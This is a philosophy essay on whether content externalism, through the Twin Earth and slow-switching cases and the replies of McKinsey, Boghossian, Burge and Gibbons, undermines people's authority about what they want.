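# Whether externalism undermines people's authority about what they want

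## What externalism says about wants, and what authority over them means

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a person thinks about or wants depends partly on their physical and social surroundings. Internalism is the rival view that it depends only on what is inside the person. Externalism grew out of arguments that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge published in the 1970s, and most of the discussion since has concerned beliefs. But the arguments also apply to desires, where they challenge the common-sense view that people know what they want, and generally know it better than anyone else does. If what someone wants depends on facts about their surroundings that they have never looked into, it is not obvious how they could know what they want by reflection alone.

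### Two people who say "I want water"

Take a man, Oscar, who comes in thirsty from the garden and says "I want water". On a remote planet, Twin Earth, his exact duplicate says the same words at the same moment. The planets differ in one respect. There is no H2O on Twin Earth; its rivers and taps hold another liquid, whose long chemical formula Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, abbreviated to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two apart. (Human bodies are mostly H2O, so an exact duplicate could not really exist there. Philosophers agree to overlook this.)

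Putnam set the example in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, and allowed that the two men might match in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. He held that the word "water" nevertheless applied to H2O on Earth in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and that the same-sounding word on Twin Earth applied to XYZ. His reason was that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided the glass holds what people there usually call water. Finding out which samples are the same liquid may take long investigation. So an Englishman of 1750 who came across some XYZ and called it water would have been mistaken, though no one alive could have corrected him. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because two speakers can be alike inside and still mean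 different things.

Colin McGinn and Burge extended that conclusion from words to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. People use the word "water" to report what Oscar wants. His duplicate has never touched water, or heard of it from anyone who had, and his word "water" does not refer to it. It would therefore be wrong to report that the duplicate wants water. He wants twin water, the stuff on his own planet.

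On Burge's view, the twins want different things, rather than wanting the same thing and living near different samples of it. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge described a person who applies one belief first to one apple and then to another. The belief may be true of the first apple and false of the second, while the person's state of mind stays the same. Burge holds that the twins differ from this case because they do not share one thought that they apply to different liquids. If Oscar were moved to Twin Earth overnight, he would wake up still wanting water, although the planet has none.

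Philosophers call content of this sort wide content, meaning that it depends on the thinker's surroundings as well as on what goes on inside the thinker. Ordinary cases show this kind of dependence too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out, a mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. An indistinguishable mark made by a surgeon would not be a mosquito bite. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) can be adapted to wants. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between British and American English, so a Briton and an American who both sincerely say "I want chicory" want different leaves, even if neither can tell the two apart.

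While a belief is true or false, a desire has a satisfaction condition, meaning what would have to be so for the person to get what they want. Oscar's is that he gets some H2O to drink, and his duplicate's is that he gets some XYZ. If their glasses were switched, both men would quench their thirst and be content, but neither would get what he wanted. That sounds wrong at first, partly because a thirsty man also wants to stop being thirsty and to have something cool in his mouth, and either liquid will do for those. The only want XYZ fails to satisfy is the want for water. The externalist's verdict sounds better with other goods. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, remarked that most people care whether their wedding ring really is gold, though not everyone who wears one could tell. A bride with a good fake has not got the ring she wanted, even if she is happy with it and no jeweller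 ever examines it.

All this assumes that getting water in any way satisfies a want for water. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, reject that assumption. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk but has no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. If they are right, the satisfaction condition of Oscar's want is narrower than "he drinks some H2O", since a glass of ditch water would not satisfy it. But XYZ would not meet the narrower condition either, so the twins' wants still differ.

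Many philosophers reject the externalist's verdict, including Eddy Zemach, D. H. Mellor, Tim Crane, Gabriel Segal and Katalin Farkas. Jerry Fodor and David Chalmers accept wide content but argue that there is also narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the person. In a 2009 poll cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism, and 20% endorsed internalism.

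One objection to externalism is stronger for wants than for beliefs. Farkas (2003) argues in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* that a feature of things cannot enter a person's concept merely because it is there, if it plays no part in how the person experiences or sorts them. Someone may have learned the concept of a crack only from cracks less than half a centimetre deep. If depth doesn't matter to her, it does not follow that her concept covers only shallow cracks. Similarly, if Oscar does not care what his drink is made of, it is unclear why what he wants should exclude XYZ. An externalist can answer that people often care about getting the real thing, whatever that turns out to be, and that both twins may care about it in the same way while the real thing differs between their planets. This is plausible for gold rings but less so for a drink of water on a hot day, so water, the main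 example in the debate, is one of the externalist's weaker examples for desires.

### The wanting and the thing wanted

The content of a desire is what the desire is for, which a report of it states after the word "wants". The attitude is the stance the person takes toward that content, such as wanting it, believing it or fearing it. If one person hopes that it is raining and another believes that it is, they have different attitudes toward the same content. In Jackson's *Narrow Content and Representation*, the two most common attitudes differ in that belief represents how people take things to be, while desire represents how they would like things to be. Oscar and his duplicate both have the attitude of wanting, but the contents of their desires differ.

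People can be wrong about whether they want something and about what they want. In Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want*, an office worker named Jim believes that he wants to be chief executive of his paper company. We could naturally question whether Jim really wants the job or only likes the idea of being the sort of man who does, but we would not be questioning which job he had in mind. Externalism raises no new doubts about whether a person wants something. It bears on the content of the desire. Even if we grant that Oscar wants something to drink, we can ask whether it is water that he wants and whether he can tell.

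Desires also differ in whether the person is thinking of them. A passing wish for water occupies Oscar for a moment. A standing desire, such as a desire to live near clean water, is one he has even while asleep or busy with something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes standing desires as consisting, partly or wholly, in dispositions. Someone who wants lemonade, for example, tends to go to the refrigerator when they come to believe there is lemonade in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. The Twin Earth argument applies to both kinds of desire, since the duplicate's dispositions lead him through the same steps to an identical refrigerator for a different drink. But standing desires raise a further question about self-knowledge. Oscar can notice a passing wish as it happens, but it is less clear what he could notice when a disposition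 is not showing itself. Most of the wants that matter to other people, such as where someone wants to live or whom they want in office, are standing ones.

### What "authority" can mean

First-person authority means that, other things equal, a person's sincere word about their own mind counts as better than anyone else's. The phrase covers several different claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

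The strongest kind of authority is infallibility, which means that if Oscar believes he wants water, then he does. Hardly anyone now defends this across the board, and ordinary cases can refute it without Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes she distrusts her mother because her therapist says so, when in fact she trusts her.

Byrne uses "privileged access" for a more modest claim, that people's beliefs about their own mental states, when formed in the usual way, are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about anyone else's. Jim believes that he wants tea and that his officemate Pam wants coffee. His evidence about Pam is good, because she normally has coffee at this hour and is heading for the kitchen. But she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. It is much harder to describe a case in which Jim is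 wrong about wanting tea, though Byrne allows that it could happen, and that beliefs about one's desires may be somewhat less secure than beliefs about one's beliefs.

Peculiar access is a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else can use to know it. Jim can sit in his cubicle and know that he wants tea, but to find out whether Pam wants tea, he has to ask her or watch what she does. Peculiar access isn't guaranteed to be a good way of knowing. An anxious man has his own way of telling that he is anxious, but his friends may be better judges of it. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Byrne adds that neither peculiar nor privileged access entails the other, though peculiar access presumably explains privileged access. When philosophers speak of armchair knowledge of one's own mind, they mean peculiar access, which is knowledge gained by reflection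 without investigating the outside world.

On another view, authority is a right to have others take one's word, rather than a kind of knowledge. The *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) sets out a version that Crispin Wright finds in Wittgenstein, on which a person's views about their own mind are superior because of a basic rule about what anyone may correctly think of that mind, not because of any cognitive advantage. On this view, someone who answers "I want tea" with "no, you don't" has ordinarily misunderstood how talk about minds works. Byrne disagrees. He argues that treating Jim as the authority has little to do with politeness or convention, because Jim earns his authority by then drinking the tea and being visibly satisfied.

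Byrne's test is a fair way to tell whether someone wants tea or coffee, but it can't distinguish a want from its twin. Oscar would be just as visibly satisfied if he drank XYZ instead of water. So if people's authority about their wants rests on their later behaviour, Oscar has no authority about whether he wants water or XYZ, which is supposed to be the difference between him and his duplicate.

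Arguments from externalism and evidence about how people report their wants threaten different parts of this authority. In the slow-switching argument, a person moves without noticing to different surroundings, and their words and thoughts gradually come to be about different things. If reflection cannot reveal the change, this threatens peculiar access. It also threatens privileged access, since an onlooker who knew of the move might know better than the person what the person now wants. Puzzles about memory after such a move concern access to past wants. When someone only partly understands a word they use, an expert may know better than they do what would satisfy them, which challenges privileged access and, over details, the right to have others take one's word. Experiments in which people misdescribe their own preferences also bear on privileged access, though usually to the attitude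 and its causes rather than to its content. A machine that knew a person's wants better than the person did would end privileged access but not peculiar access, because the machine would still be working from the outside. The right to have one's word taken is the hardest to undermine in any of these ways, because a rule about how to treat speakers does not depend on how well they know their own wants, though people might come to see less point in the rule if speakers turned out to know them very badly.

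### The simple argument for a conflict

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* gives the plainest form of the worry, which has two premises. What Oscar wants depends partly on his surroundings, and he cannot find out what they are like without investigating them. So it seems that he cannot find out what he wants without investigating them either, which would make armchair knowledge of one's own wants impossible.

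The conclusion does not follow, because we can ordinarily know a thing without first knowing what it depends on. Burge used perception to make this point in 1988. He called it "a fundamental mistake" to think that perceptual knowledge of physical things requires prior knowledge of the conditions that make it possible (quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, 2004). A woman who sees a cup on the table knows that it is there. The light has to be normal and her eyes have to be working, but she need not have checked either or know any optics. Likewise, Oscar may have needed some contact with water in order to want it, but he can know that he wants it without first establishing that he had any.

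Michael McKinsey thinks that externalism and armchair knowledge conflict, but in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access* (1991) he agrees that this is a bad argument for that conclusion. Oscar could not have existed without his mother, yet he can know that he exists without first knowing that she did. The argument still fails if the dependence is logical, because any proposition has infinitely many logical consequences, and nobody works through them all before knowing it.

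Still, Burge's reply only removes a reason for thinking that Oscar cannot know from the armchair what he wants. It does not explain how he can. People have to look to find out many things that depend on their surroundings. Nobody can tell purely by introspection whether he is standing to the left of a table, or whether the mark itching on his arm is a mosquito bite, since a mark left by a surgeon might itch in exactly the same way. Compatibilists, who hold that externalism and armchair knowledge of one's own mind can both be true, must explain why wanting water is different from these cases.

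### McKinsey's argument

McKinsey's own argument starts by granting armchair knowledge and derives something absurd from it. His example is the thought that water is wet, but he also means the argument to cover desires. Suppose Oscar knows by reflection that he wants water. If externalism is true, and thought experiments are enough to establish it, he can also know by reflection that nobody could want water unless some condition in the outside world held. Jessica Brown and Paul Boghossian later specified that there must be, or have been, either water or a community of speakers with the concept of it. From these two pieces of knowledge, Oscar can prove without leaving his armchair that the world contains, or has contained, water or people with the concept of it. But nobody can know that without looking, so either Oscar does not know by reflection that he wants water, or externalism is false.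 The argument needs only the assumption that a person can reason from two things they know to a third, not the discredited principle that knowing something requires first knowing whatever it depends on.

Most of the replies dispute the claim that Oscar can know without investigation what wanting water requires. Wanting water may depend on there being water, but in the way that Oscar depends on his mother, which he has to find out. McKinsey answers that this would make externalism trivial, because every mental state Oscar has depends on his mother in that way, and nobody counts them all as wide for that reason. Anthony Brueckner responds that the dependence in the Twin Earth story is on water, which is specific to the content of Oscar's want, whereas his mother is not specific to anything he thinks.

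Philosophers also dispute the details of the condition. Burge allowed that a solitary thinker on a waterless planet might acquire the concept of water by theorising, if he hypothesised a molecule of H2O. Brown and Boghossian replied that if Oscar has no views about chemistry, he can know that he did not acquire the concept that way. But no one has shown that the list of possible routes is complete. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* also distinguishes the claim that content depends partly on the environment from the easily confused claim that nobody can have the concept of water without having interacted with water. Twin Earth supports the first claim, but McKinsey's argument needs something closer to the second.

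Desires make that stronger claim look even more doubtful, because people want things that do not exist. Boghossian imagined a Dry Earth, whose inhabitants are under the illusion that a clear liquid runs from their taps and fills their lakes. When one of them says "I want water", it is hard to deny that he wants something. An externalist who agrees has to explain what fixes the content of his desire when there is no liquid to fix it.

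Other philosophers do not dispute the premises. Martin Davies and Wright argue that the deduction cannot give Oscar any new warrant for its conclusion, since he has to assume the conclusion to begin with. Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer accept that if externalism is true, people can know some facts about their surroundings without investigating them. Disputing what Oscar can know about the requirements for wanting water seems the strongest of these replies, since it does not require giving up either ordinary deduction or the idea that finding out about the world takes investigation.

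Even if McKinsey is right, Oscar loses less than McKinsey's title suggests, as Byrne has pointed out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. McKinsey uses "privileged access" to mean the possibility of finding out about one's own states just by thinking, which is peculiar access. Without it, Oscar would have to learn that he wants water much as his neighbours learn it, from what he says and does and from what runs in the local rivers. He could still know it better than they do, because he is present whenever he reaches for a glass and they are not. Gilbert Ryle thought there was little more to self-knowledge than that.

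## The slow-switching argument

The slow-switching argument directly challenges Oscar's knowledge of what he wants, which McKinsey grants at the start of his own argument. The question is whether Oscar could have this knowledge after living for years on Twin Earth.

### Oscar's move

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a secret government operative moves Oscar to Twin Earth one night while he sleeps. *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown* (Mandik 2010) adds that Oscar replaces his duplicate, so he wakes to what look like his own house, job and family, and never finds out about the move. Suppose he says "I want water" on the day before the move, on the morning after it, and again years later.

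The day before the switch, Oscar's sentence expresses a desire for water, which a glass from his tap satisfies. The next morning it expresses the same desire, but XYZ now comes out of the tap, so drinking it quenches his thirst without giving him the water he wanted. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, makes the matching point about belief: a newcomer who points at some XYZ and says "That's water" says something false.

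Gibbons continues that the same remark is true after Oscar has spent several years on the planet, because his word "water" has come to apply to XYZ. His "I want water" now expresses a desire for twin water, which the tap water there satisfies. So when Oscar drank, he at first got what he wanted, then for a time did not, and eventually did again. He never noticed a change in his thirst, his drink or his contentment afterwards.

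Externalists think the change is gradual because what a word applies to depends on how a person has dealt with things and with other speakers over time, and one glass of XYZ does not outweigh decades of water. Burge distinguished slow switches from quick ones. Mulnix's *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* explains that in a quick switch the person does not stay long enough for their thoughts to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports Jane Heal's account of what happens in a slow one. On Putnam's theory, the samples of a liquid that people remember and can recognise again set the standard for what else its name applies to. When Oscar arrives, nearly all his samples are on Earth. After a while, samples from Twin Earth set the standard instead.

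Nobody has said how long the switch takes. Heal points out that if someone asked Oscar in the first few days what he meant by "water", he would mention last week's bath, the glass in front of him and the ice he skated on last winter, so his examples would include both liquids. Mandik treats the rate of switching as a separate puzzle for externalism. The slow-switching argument does not need an answer, because Burge stipulated that the person is definitely thinking one thought at some times and definitely thinking its twin at others. In between, there may be no fact about which liquid Oscar wants. If so, his inability to tell would not count against his authority, since nobody else could tell either.

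### From not noticing to not knowing

Applied to Oscar some years after the move, the argument runs as follows.

1. Oscar now wants twin water, whereas before the move he wanted water.
2. Nothing seems different to him.
3. So he cannot tell by reflection whether he wants water or twin water.
4. So he does not know by reflection what he wants.

Step 1 comes from externalism, and step 2 is part of the story. Step 3 seems to follow from them. But step 4 follows from step 3 only if we add the discrimination premise, that knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the alternatives. Someone who rejects this premise can accept steps 1 to 3 and still hold that Oscar knew he wanted water before the move and knows he wants twin water now. He would lack only comparative knowledge of content, the ability to tell whether two of his thoughts have the same content. Most compatibilists are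 willing to concede that he lacks this.

Burge used the case in 1988 to resist the step from 3 to 4. He described a person who moves back and forth between the planets, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* quotes him as saying that this person has "no signs of the differences in his thoughts". Burge denied that the person is ignorant of his own thoughts. Someone can know by looking that a glass contains water without being able to tell water from every imaginable counterfeit, and Burge saw no reason to require more of self-knowledge. He explained how the person knows his thoughts by appealing to judgements that make themselves true, an account that fits passing thoughts better than wants.

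Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, reads Burge as treating the switch only as a logical possibility, too remote to threaten anyone's knowledge. That cannot be Burge's whole view, because in a passage Mulnix quotes, Burge holds that a person who really does move between "actual home and actual twin-home situations" is still right about his thoughts and as fully justified as ever.

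Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, used the case against Burge. He agreed that the discrimination premise is too strong if it covers every possible alternative. A man can know that he has a dime in his hand without being able to tell it from every conceivable fake. But if counterfeit money is common, he must be able to rule out that his coin is counterfeit, even if he doesn't know the fakes exist. Boghossian therefore stipulated that Twin Earth is real and that someone has been moving his thinker back and forth between the planets. Wanting water is then a relevant alternative to wanting twin water, meaning a possibility of error that the thinker must be able to rule out to know what he wants. Boghossian argued that the thinker could rule it out only by reasoning from evidence about his surroundings, which he doesn't have. The argument leaves open how often real people face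 anything like these switches.

Boghossian's own example was the thought "I have arthritis", on a Twin Earth where people apply the word to all rheumatoid ailments. Gallegos restates the argument with "I want water". It works equally well with this example because it does not depend on which attitude the thinker takes.

Even this weaker premise is open to challenge. Gibbons imagines someone who sees a duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are lifelike, the person would have mistaken one for a duck, so their true belief is partly luck and is not knowledge. If the decoys are crude, the person would have recognised one as a decoy, so they know they are looking at a duck without needing to reason about decoys. Whether they know depends on whether they would have been wrong if the alternative had been true.

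Gibbons argues that Oscar is like the person among crude decoys. A conscious desire normally causes the belief that one has it, and the belief takes its content from the desire. Similarly, a man walking around his kitchen counts as looking for water because a desire for water causes his walking, and he need not do anything else to be looking for water in particular. So if Oscar had wanted water instead of twin water, he would have believed that he wanted water, and he would not have been wrong.

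This reply shows that "telling apart" is ambiguous. Oscar can tell his two wants apart in the sense that his beliefs about his wants differ when the wants differ. But he cannot compare the two wants and say that they are different, and step 3 is true only if telling apart means making this comparison. The examples of fake coins and lifelike decoys show only that knowledge requires the first ability, because the person in them would have had the same belief about a fake or a decoy and been mistaken. Boghossian needs another reason to think that knowledge requires comparison.

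Sanford Goldberg's version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, comes closer to supplying it. Suppose Oscar learns that he has been switched several times. He now recognises that his words "I want water" might express either of two desires, and he has no way to tell which. Goldberg holds that Oscar therefore does not know the content of what he is saying. It would be odd for Oscar to insist that he knows which liquid he wants while admitting that he has no idea which it is. But this version applies only to people who have learned that they may have been switched, so it does not challenge anyone else's knowledge.

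### Boghossian's trilemma

Boghossian also argues, apart from the switch, that if the content of a thought depends on its relations to other things, no one can know that content. He holds that people must know their thoughts by inference from other beliefs, by inner observation, or without any empirical basis, and he finds a fault in each option.

He begins his case against inference with Ryle's view that people work out their own attitudes from their behaviour. But someone who thinks "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" knows at once what they have thought, before the thought could affect anything they do. The same goes for a wish for water that crosses Oscar's mind during a meeting he cannot leave. The argument is less persuasive for Oscar's standing desire to live near clean water, which has had years to show in his behaviour.

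He adds an argument that depends on internalism about justification, the view that a belief is justified only if the person can see, from their own standpoint, what supports it. This is a different doctrine from internalism about content. Suppose Oscar infers that he wants water from his belief that he keeps glancing at the tap. To be justified, he must know that he has that belief. If he knows this by inference too, he needs a further belief, which he must also know he has, and so on without end.

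The lecture notes *Boghossian’s argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004) point out that the regress argument refutes only the view that all self-knowledge is inferential. Oscar could still infer all his desires from his beliefs, as long as he knew some of those beliefs in another way. Someone who thinks that a reliable process is enough for justification can also avoid the regress.

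Boghossian's argument against inner observation best explains why externalism should be a problem. He assumes that inspecting a thing reveals only its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of how it relates to other things. If externalism is true, being a desire for water is not an intrinsic property of Oscar's desire, so looking inward will not reveal it. Boghossian does not rely on the discredited principle that knowing something requires first knowing whatever it depends on.

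Dimes seem to be a counterexample, since a coin's value depends on economic and social arrangements, yet we can tell the value by looking at the coin. Boghossian replies that we can do this only because the value is stamped on the metal. He imagines a currency in which all coins look the same and a coin's value depends on which mint made it, so nobody could tell a five-cent piece from a ten-cent piece by inspecting it. He argues that thoughts are like those coins because they have no stamp that varies with their content. Even with ordinary dimes, we infer the value from the stamp, whereas we do not seem to infer what we are thinking.

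Giving up externalism and saying that content depends only on what is inside the person would not help. Boghossian notes that, on the leading theories of that kind, a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role, meaning what tends to produce it and what it tends to lead to. Causal role is also a relation, and one cannot observe it at a glance. So if Boghossian's argument works, Oscar cannot know by inner observation that he wants water rather than gin, and internalists have as much to explain as externalists do. But if Gibbons is right that beliefs about desires take their content directly from the desires, Oscar does not have to inspect anything to know what he wants.

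The remaining possibility is that people know their own thoughts on the basis of nothing. Some judgements need no evidence. For example, anyone who thinks "I am here now" is right, and is entitled to think so without checking. Boghossian argues that knowledge of one's own mind does need evidence. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults report on their inner states better than children do, and everyone is sometimes ignorant of their own inner states or mistaken about them. He thinks the only convincing explanation is that people are sometimes well placed to gather the relevant evidence and sometimes not.

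The lecture notes on Burge ask where ordinary a priori knowledge would fit into this scheme. This is a good question because arithmetic does not rest on observation, yet people make mistakes in it, do better when they concentrate and improve with age. Another difficulty is clearest with desires. The familiar mistakes, such as the one Jim may be making about wanting to be chief executive, concern the attitude. They suggest that people need evidence to know *that* they want something, but not to know *which* thing they have in mind, and externalism puts only the second kind of knowledge in doubt. Gibbons treats the two separately and explains only how people know the content. He admits that he has no account of how they know that they want something rather than believe it.

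Boghossian called the result a paradox and did not conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds. He expected one of the three options to work in the end, since the idea of acting intentionally presupposes that people know what they think and want. He still saw no satisfactory solution when he republished the paper in 2008, as Littlejohn (2009) observed in the review *Content and Justification*.

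### Whether the old want survives the move

There are two readings of what happens to Oscar's concepts over the years. On the replacement reading, the concept of twin water replaces the concept of water, and he can no longer think about water at all. On the coexistence reading, he keeps the old concept and acquires the new one, with one word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls replacement the default reading and lists Burge, Boghossian and Gibbons as favouring coexistence, though in 1989 Boghossian assumed replacement for simplicity.

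The readings give different accounts of homesickness. Suppose Oscar grew up in a village on Earth with a good spring, and was living in a city when the operative moved him to Twin Earth, which has a matching village and spring. Years later he says, "I want the water back home."

If the new concept has replaced the old one, he is longing for twin water. If "home" still refers to the village on Earth, he wants twin water from a place that has none, so nothing could satisfy him. If "home" has shifted too, he is longing for a spring he has never tasted. Neither description is believable for someone who misses the water he grew up with.

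If the two concepts coexist, he can long for the water he remembers from the spring on Earth. A trip to the village on Twin Earth would cheer him up, but he would not get what he longed for. When he asks a waiter for "water" that evening, he wants twin water. He then has desires for two different liquids, expresses both with the word "water" and believes they are for the same thing.

Gibbons gives a reason to prefer coexistence. We can easily see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. As a comparison, he describes a woman with two cousins, both called Vinnie. They look alike, she has never seen them together, and she thinks they are one man. Talking about a wedding with her mother's family, she says that Vinnie can dance, and she means the cousin who danced there. Later, with her father's family, she says the same of the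 other cousin. The example also applies to wants. If she tells each family that she would like to see Vinnie again, she wants to see a different man each time.

Boghossian had raised a difficulty for this reading. If both concepts are available, something has to settle which of them a given thought involves, but the two thoughts come with the same words, feelings and effects. Gibbons answers that the history of the particular thought settles it, as the memory of the wedding does for the first remark about Vinnie. That works well for the spring and the waiter, but Heal describes a harder case. Suppose Oscar says "I want the water here to taste like the water I had as a child". He is comparing, so he seems to mean one liquid by both uses of "water". We could argue from the liquid in front of him that both refer to twin water, or from the liquid he remembers that both refer to water, and neither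 argument is clearly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other possibilities, including that his later concept covers both liquids, in which case either would satisfy him.

Goldberg's proposal for such cases gives Oscar some say in how we interpret his words. By default, we interpret them by his present surroundings. We may set the default aside if he means to report a particular event that happened on Earth and would reject the Twin Earth interpretation on learning of the switch. Goldberg was writing about statements and beliefs, but the test suits longings well. If Oscar learned of the switch, he might well protest that he had been missing his own village's spring. He would be less likely to protest that the waiter had brought him the wrong drink.

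The slow-switching argument is also harder to dismiss if the two concepts coexist. If Oscar has lost the old concept, he cannot consider the possibility that he wants water. Boghossian thinks he must still be able to exclude it, just as never having heard of counterfeit money does not help someone know that a dime is real when there are fakes around. But if Oscar has both concepts, he may have both desires on the same afternoon, and the alternative he is supposed to rule out is then another of his own desires.

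### What Oscar would not know

Even if the argument is sound, Oscar still knows that he is thirsty and wants a cold drink. He does not know which of two contents his desire has; that is, he cannot say whether the stuff he wants now is the stuff he wanted before the move, although the operative who moved him could. This is different from ignorance of chemistry, since people knew that they wanted water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

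When he wants an ordinary glass of water, this would do him no harm, because the tap supplies what he now wants. It would matter more if he wanted something from his life before the move. If he has kept his old concept and offers to pay for a crate of water from a spring he knew as a child, the operative knows that nobody on the planet can sell it to him.

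## Judgements that make themselves true, and why "I want" is not one of them

Burge replies to the slow-switching argument by taking the last of Boghossian's three options, on which people know some of their thoughts without any evidence. He holds that certain judgements about one's own mind are true simply because the person makes them. If so, Oscar cannot be mistaken about what he is thinking, however often the operative moves him, but this leaves open whether he can be mistaken about what he wants.

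### A judgement that contains what it reports

Descartes observed that anyone who thinks "I am now thinking" is bound to be right. Burge noticed that the same holds when the person adds what they are thinking. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He cannot make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of it. Burge calls such judgements "basic self-knowledge". *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* defines them as judgements where making the judgement puts the person into the state they judge themselves to be in. Philosophers also call them self-verifying.

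Moving to Twin Earth does not change this. Before the move, Oscar's thought is about water because of his surroundings and history, and his judgement is about water too because it contains that thought. Some years later, both are about twin water. To be mistaken, Oscar would have to be thinking about one liquid while judging that he was thinking about the other. That cannot happen, because the thought he reports is the one his judgement contains. He does not need to know which planet he is on, or that the planet affects what he is thinking about.

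Burge contrasted this with perception. When a woman judges that there is a cup on the table, the cup is separate from her judgement, so a fake could replace the cup without changing her judgement. Anyone else in the room can also see the cup. Oscar's thought is part of his judgement about it, and nobody else can make a judgement that contains his thought. So containment would explain peculiar access as well as accuracy.

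Bernecker (2009), in *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, calls this the inclusion account and credits John Heil with developing it alongside Burge. He thinks it has an advantage over causal accounts, such as Gibbons's view that a conscious thought causes the belief about it. Brie Gertler had objected that a causal connection can make people's beliefs about their own minds very reliable, but that beliefs about other people's minds could in principle be just as reliable. Containment makes the two kinds of belief different in principle.

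T. Parent objects that the words "with this very thought" tie the judgement only to itself, and not to the thought that water is wet. But Parent also argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, that Burge can drop the phrase. The judgement contains the thought that water is wet, just as the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the words "water is wet".

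This works only if the judgement states the thought explicitly. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, cites Rockney Jacobsen's example "I assert what Kant asserted", which is false if the speaker has misunderstood Kant. People often state their wants in this form. A diner who tells the waiter "I want what she's having" may not know what is on the other plate.

Donald Davidson reached a similar result through language. *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* (McCullagh, 2002) explains his view with the example of a speaker who says "Wagner died happy." On this view, the speaker knows what he is stating because he can specify when it would be true, namely if and only if Wagner died happy. He describes this condition in the same words he used to make the statement, so the two match whatever his surroundings make the words mean. Davidson rejected a comparison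 between thinking of water and being sunburned, which raises the same worry as the mosquito bite. In his view, people do not learn what they think by examining their thoughts the way a doctor examines a patient's skin.

Davidson's idea also applies to satisfaction conditions. Oscar can say "My desire for water is satisfied if and only if I get some water" and be right on either planet, and so can his duplicate. But he can say the equivalent about gin, which he has never wanted, so the formula ensures only that he correctly states what would satisfy a desire if he has it, not that he has it.

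### Whether a judgement that cannot be false is knowledge

Several philosophers suspect that Burge has shown only that Oscar's judgements about his own thoughts can't be wrong, and not that Oscar knows what he is thinking. Someone who guesses the answer to a sum may hit on a number that could not have been wrong, and still not know the answer. Similarly, a lost walker who says "I am here" is right but still doesn't know where he is.

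McCullagh argues that Burge and Davidson make self-knowledge too easy. His example comes from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, in which the robber Perry Smith remarks that "the ineffable happens", apparently meaning that unexpected things happen. His partner Dick says that Perry uses "hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of". Perry can quote his own sentence and state its truth condition, and he can think "I am thinking that the ineffable happens", so he meets both Davidson's and Burge's conditions for self-knowledge. Yet in an ordinary sense he does not know what he is saying. McCullagh argues that these conditions cannot be what people have in mind when they credit one another with self-knowledge, because practically every speaker meets them, so the credit would not distinguish one speaker from another.

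McCullagh proposes that different attitudes require different self-knowledge. Perry knows enough to state that the ineffable happens, but not enough for his statement to express the belief behind it, which is about the unexpected. The same mismatch can occur with desires. If Perry announced that he wanted to do something ineffable, the thought in his announcement would be about the ineffable, whatever he actually wanted to do.

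Anthony Brueckner objects that if Oscar knows from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet, he should be able to infer that he is not thinking that twin water is wet. Once he takes seriously the possibility of a switch, though, he can hardly be confident of that from the armchair. Brueckner concludes that Oscar did not know he was thinking that water is wet either. This argument relies on something close to the discrimination premise, so it is a difficulty for compatibilists generally rather than for Burge in particular. If Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge, he may still know what he is thinking, just as a walker can know that he is at this bend in the path without knowing whether he passed it an hour ago.

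Burge answers the general worry by arguing that a person can have a right to a belief without being able to defend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out his distinction between justification, which consists of reasons the person has, and entitlement, which the person need not understand or even describe. A small child is entitled to believe what she sees, although she could not say why she should trust her eyes.

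Burge argues that people are entitled to judgements about their own minds because critical reasoning depends on them. In critical reasoning, as he defines it, people consider their attitudes as reasons and ask whether they are good ones. A woman does this when she asks whether her wish to live by the sea is a good enough reason to sell her house. If she were not entitled to judge that she has the wish, there would be no sense in evaluating it. Kraay quotes Burge as saying that the entitlement "must include judgements about beliefs, intentions, wants, as well as occurrent thoughts". According to *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998), Burge regards the entitlement as neutral about whether those states depend on anything outside the body, so externalism gives no reason to withdraw it.

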